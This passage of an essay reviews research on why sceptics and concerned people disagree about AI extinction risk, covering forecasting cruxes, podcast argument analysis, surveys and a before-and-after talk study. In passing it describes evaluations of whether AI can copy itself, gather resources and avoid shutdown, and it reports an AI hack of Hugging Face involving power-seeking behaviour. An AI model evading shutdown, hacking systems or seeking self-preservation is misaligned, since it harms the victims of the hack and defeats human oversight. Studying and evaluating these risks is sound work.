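The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics wanted to know whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction at 5% or more by 2030. Concerned participants wanted to know whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, would halve their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people expect their peers to change their minds only if they learn something important. That is reasonable for one person, but if everyone in a group waits for the others to become worried, the group may react too slowly.

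Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate of the risk if American economic growth reached 4% a year, or if the US government required companies to test AI before releasing it. Participants disagreed about what an economic explosion would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 would become more worried about existential catastrophe and eight would become less worried. Some thought such growth would show that AI was dangerously powerful, and others thought it would show that people had learnt to control it.

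### Whether an answer would bring two people together

A question can be informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. The study's other measure, the value of discrimination, is how much closer two people should expect to be once they know the answer. If one gives U a probability a and the other gives it b, their disagreement is:

D = (a − b) × [log(a ÷ (1 − a)) − log(b ÷ (1 − b))]

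This adds up what each of them would gain, in a standard forecasting score, by switching to the other's estimate if the other were right. Then:

Value of discrimination = D now − [P(C) × D if C + P(not C) × D if not C]

The two people may also disagree about P(C), so the researchers used the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means the answer should bring their views closer together, and a negative result means it should push them further apart.

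In an invented example, Alice gives extinction from AI a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They mainly disagree about whether AI will cause that explosion, and finding out would remove 99% of their disagreement about extinction.

The researchers found nothing like that for the typical pair of real participants. The best shared crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could do three things in the real world: find ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. It was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The report works through the answers of a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

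| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, as things stand | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise chance that evaluators find the abilities is 22%. By the formula above, learning the answer should reduce the pair's disagreement by 5.35%, which the report presents as a drop from 22.7 points to 21.48. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives 21.7 points, so the pair should end up about one point closer. Blake's estimate would hardly change either way, so nearly all of this would come from Yael becoming less worried if 2030 passed without such a finding.

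Yael shouldn't expect the gap to shrink even that much. With her own 31.5% in place of the compromise, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because someone who could predict which way the evidence would move her on average should have moved already. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap shrinks to 20.9 points. The 5% therefore comes from using a compromise between their differing forecasts of what the evaluators will find.

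The figure is also a median, and some pairs had much better cruxes. The same question would remove 23% of the disagreement between a sceptic called Flint and a concerned participant called Riley. The researchers also didn't ask what people would believe if several of the events happened together, so we don't know whether ten small cruxes would remove much of the disagreement or mostly overlap.

Some answers would push people further apart. Riley gave existential catastrophe a 30% chance, and would go down to 15% if the named alignment researchers halved their estimates and up to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Since both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, they should expect their disagreement to grow by about 10%. The sceptical median would also stay the same if most people who had thought carefully about alignment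 agreed on a solution that should work in principle, while the concerned median would fall from 25% to 2%.

### What has happened since 2023

The question about METR stays open until the end of 2030. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself. It found that five leading models were not yet a credible threat, though they could do many of the required tasks and were improving quickly. That August, METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by replicating out of control.

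The July 2026 Hugging Face hack involved newer systems, but breaking into another company's computers doesn't settle the crux, which requires METR or a similar group to find all three abilities.

Another of the study's questions may be closer to an answer. Participants forecast whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it had shown "power-seeking behavior", which includes autonomous hacking. The Hugging Face hack looks like an example, so the answer may depend on whether OpenAI tried to disable the system itself or only stopped what it was doing. The median sceptic gave such an attempt a 5% chance by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 30%. If one happened, the sceptics' median probability of an AI catastrophe would rise only to 0.2%, and the concerned group's to 30%. The groups would then be further apart, even though the concerned group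 had given the attempt a higher probability.

Most of the 2023 forecasts cover events up to 2030, so it is too early to score them. The earlier tournament, from which the researchers recruited the sceptics, provides more evidence. In 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening so soon, and experts 8.6%. But across the whole tournament, it found no clear relationship between how accurate people were in the short term and how much long-term risk they saw.

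The sceptics can fairly say that mathematics was never their main reason for doubting an AI catastrophe. In 2023 the median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving certain new mathematical problems by 2030, twice the median in the concerned group, and didn't consider such a success informative about existential catastrophe. But the sceptics relied on AI taking a long time to surpass people at everything, and anyone who predicted one difficult skill ten years too late has reason to recheck their predictions for the others.

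### Disagreements about what counts as evidence

The groups also had different assumptions about how the world works. Sceptics tended to assume that it usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. Concerned participants started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent species to be bad for a less intelligent one. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see a dangerous AI before being convinced.

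People can distrust long arguments without denying any particular step of the case for catastrophe, as Sempere's doubts showed, but that distrust can still determine how they judge every step. If a theorist proves that most goals give an AI a reason to seek power, someone who trusts long arguments learns something about AI, while someone who distrusts them learns only about a theory. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests studying whether people who trust such arguments also trust them in other debates, and whether they forecast more or less accurately. That would be a fairer test than asking each group to defend its own habits.

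The Institute also considers whether the two groups differ in personality. The sceptics spent longer on each question and were better at meeting deadlines, so they may be more conscientious. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. But most of the sceptics were superforecasters, so their diligence may come from forecasting and be unrelated to their scepticism about AI.

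### Comparing arguments made on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, revised in September 2026, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong compared what people had already said in public. Unlike an adversarial collaboration, this did not require people who were willing to argue with each other for weeks. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between 2018 and 2026, and used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. Two models did each task separately and a third combined their answers. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them.

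The models sorted premises into five types. "Chatbots can write working code" is a factual premise, and "they will outperform every programmer by 2030" is a forecast. Causal premises are about how one thing leads to another, for example that training on human writing gives AI human values. Evaluative premises are about what is good or bad, and definitional premises are about what a word means.

On existential risk there were 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, and leaving out pairs from the same speaker, gives 9,182 pairs. In 18% of them the two conclusions didn't really conflict, because one person could have held both. In the other 7,526, the models looked for the premises on which the two arguments clashed. They then set aside any clash that would disappear if the speakers resolved a more basic one. What remained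 were the root disagreements:

| Type of premise | Expected share, from how often speakers used it | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. The guests talked mostly about facts but disagreed mostly about what AI will do and why. The large number of pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because each conclusion appears in about a hundred pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this and estimate that causal disagreements exceed their expected share by 6 to 17 percentage points.

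One of their examples pairs LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Neither would accept human extinction. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures against new technology applies when there is no second chance. Four other disagreements depended on the one about gradual progress. This supports the suggestion that gradual progress is LeCun's crux, but the evidence covers only his stated argument, and he might stay calm even if he stopped expecting progress to be gradual.

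The low share for values fits what happened in 2023, when several sceptics thought that a 1% risk of catastrophe was far too high. A disagreement about values would be harder to detect if both speakers took their values for granted. Guests left 42.5% of the evaluative premises unstated, and the models had to infer them from the rest of the argument. A model comparing guests' sentences may also misclassify a verbal dispute as a disagreement about the future if two guests say "superintelligence" but picture different machines, as Hana and Jonas did.

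A podcast guest may also choose arguments because an audience can follow them. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be the guest's real reasons, and their method doesn't allow them to ask the guest.

### Asking AI researchers

Field (2025) asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning whether they agreed with nine statements about AI, and reported the results in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Their answers formed two clusters. People who agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to agree that we can always turn AI off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

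If all the answers in a cluster come from one picture of AI, they are not separate reasons. Someone who thinks of AI as a kind of calculator will naturally say both that it wants nothing and that it has an off switch. The survey can't prove this happened, because the answers might be correlated for other reasons.

Field instead concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. Among participants who knew about scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Participants more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

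Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship in Cambridge, who knew the terms and strongly rejected the claim that people overstate the risks. That group alone could produce much of the correlation. Field also gave participants a short passage to read. Some got arguments for AI risk and others an ordinary news article, but no passage had a clear effect on their opinions. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics of 2023 had spent 80 hours on the subject and hadn't become alarmed either.

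Field's figures for instrumental convergence also conflict. The abstract says that only 21% of participants had heard of it. According to the results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. So at least 37% knew something about it, and the abstract's figure seems to be the share who knew it well or fairly well, mislabeled as the share who had heard of it. Since 51% agreed that a drive for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI, many of them must have accepted something close to the idea without knowing the term.

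Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The study was also limited because participants could only react to statements somebody else had written. The statements came from interviews that the researcher Vael Gates conducted with about 100 AI researchers in early 2022. Field used a language model to pick out the objections in 42 of the transcripts.

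In those interviews, Gates presented the arguments for AI risk and asked people what they thought, so they could raise their own objections. According to a 2023 analysis by Gates and Maheen Shermohammed, about three-quarters of them expected humanity to develop something like AGI eventually. People who rejected the argument about alignment often said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch it. Those who rejected the argument that AI would seek power often said that nobody would design its objective that way, or that people would be watching it.

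Gates's interviews get closer to a person's own reasons than a list of statements does, because the interviewer can ask what someone means and what they would think if an objection failed. But people who have just heard an argument for the first time will give the reply that comes to mind, and may never have believed it before. Field also reports Gates's finding that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers. They may have found it clearer, but some may also judge the argument partly by who is making it, which few people would give as their reason.

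### An evening at Harvard

Newcomers sometimes change their minds quickly. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, interviewed him on stage and put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the 180 audience members gave to the same questions before and after the event.

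The question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their answer and none lowered it, with an average rise of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answer, and two lowered it.

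Before the event, people's estimates had little to do with how much they knew. In Field's survey, by contrast, people who knew less about the arguments were less worried. But this audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey with similar wording.

Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the possibility that training on human writing makes language models easier to align. Only two people moved, so the result could also be due to chance. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, the second survey came straight after the event, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the study's authors.

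The results suggest that hearing the case can alarm people, at least that evening, but they don't show which part of the case alarmed them. Someone who went from 30% to 50% may have come to expect superintelligence sooner, or to think it more likely to be hostile, or may just have liked Soares. Kestin and Soares could learn more at the next event by also asking conditional questions before and after the talk.

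### How each method would treat one sceptic

Suppose Viktor, a software engineer, first heard about AI takeover in 2012 from a colleague he found pompous, and dismissed the idea immediately. He has since forgotten the conversation. When people ask, he says that AI is only a tool. He is calm today mainly because the researchers he respects aren't worried.

If Viktor went on a podcast, he would argue that AI is only a tool, and Koçak's method would compare that claim with what his opponents say. In Field's survey, he would agree with the statement about tools and be clustered with people who share that view. Neither method would show that his calm depends on something else.

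An interviewer like Gates might find one by asking Viktor to suppose that AI had goals of its own and noticing that he stayed just as calm. The 2023 forecasting questions could go further, because Viktor would raise his estimate sharply if researchers he respects raised theirs. That would identify what sustains his belief, provided that he can predict his own reaction. At an event like the one at Harvard, he might hear a good talk and give the same answer afterwards, which would show that the talk hadn't persuaded him, but not why.

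None of these methods would reveal that someone rejected the argument because they disliked the pompous colleague who made it. To find causes like that, researchers would have to question people soon after they first hear the argument and follow them for years. They could also have a likeable speaker and an irritating one give the same talk to randomly assigned audiences. If more people rejected the argument when the irritating speaker gave it, dislike must have caused some of the rejections. The researchers still couldn't tell which listeners had rejected it for that reason, because each would have heard only one speaker, and those who disliked the speaker might sincerely give a different reason, such as that AI is only a tool.
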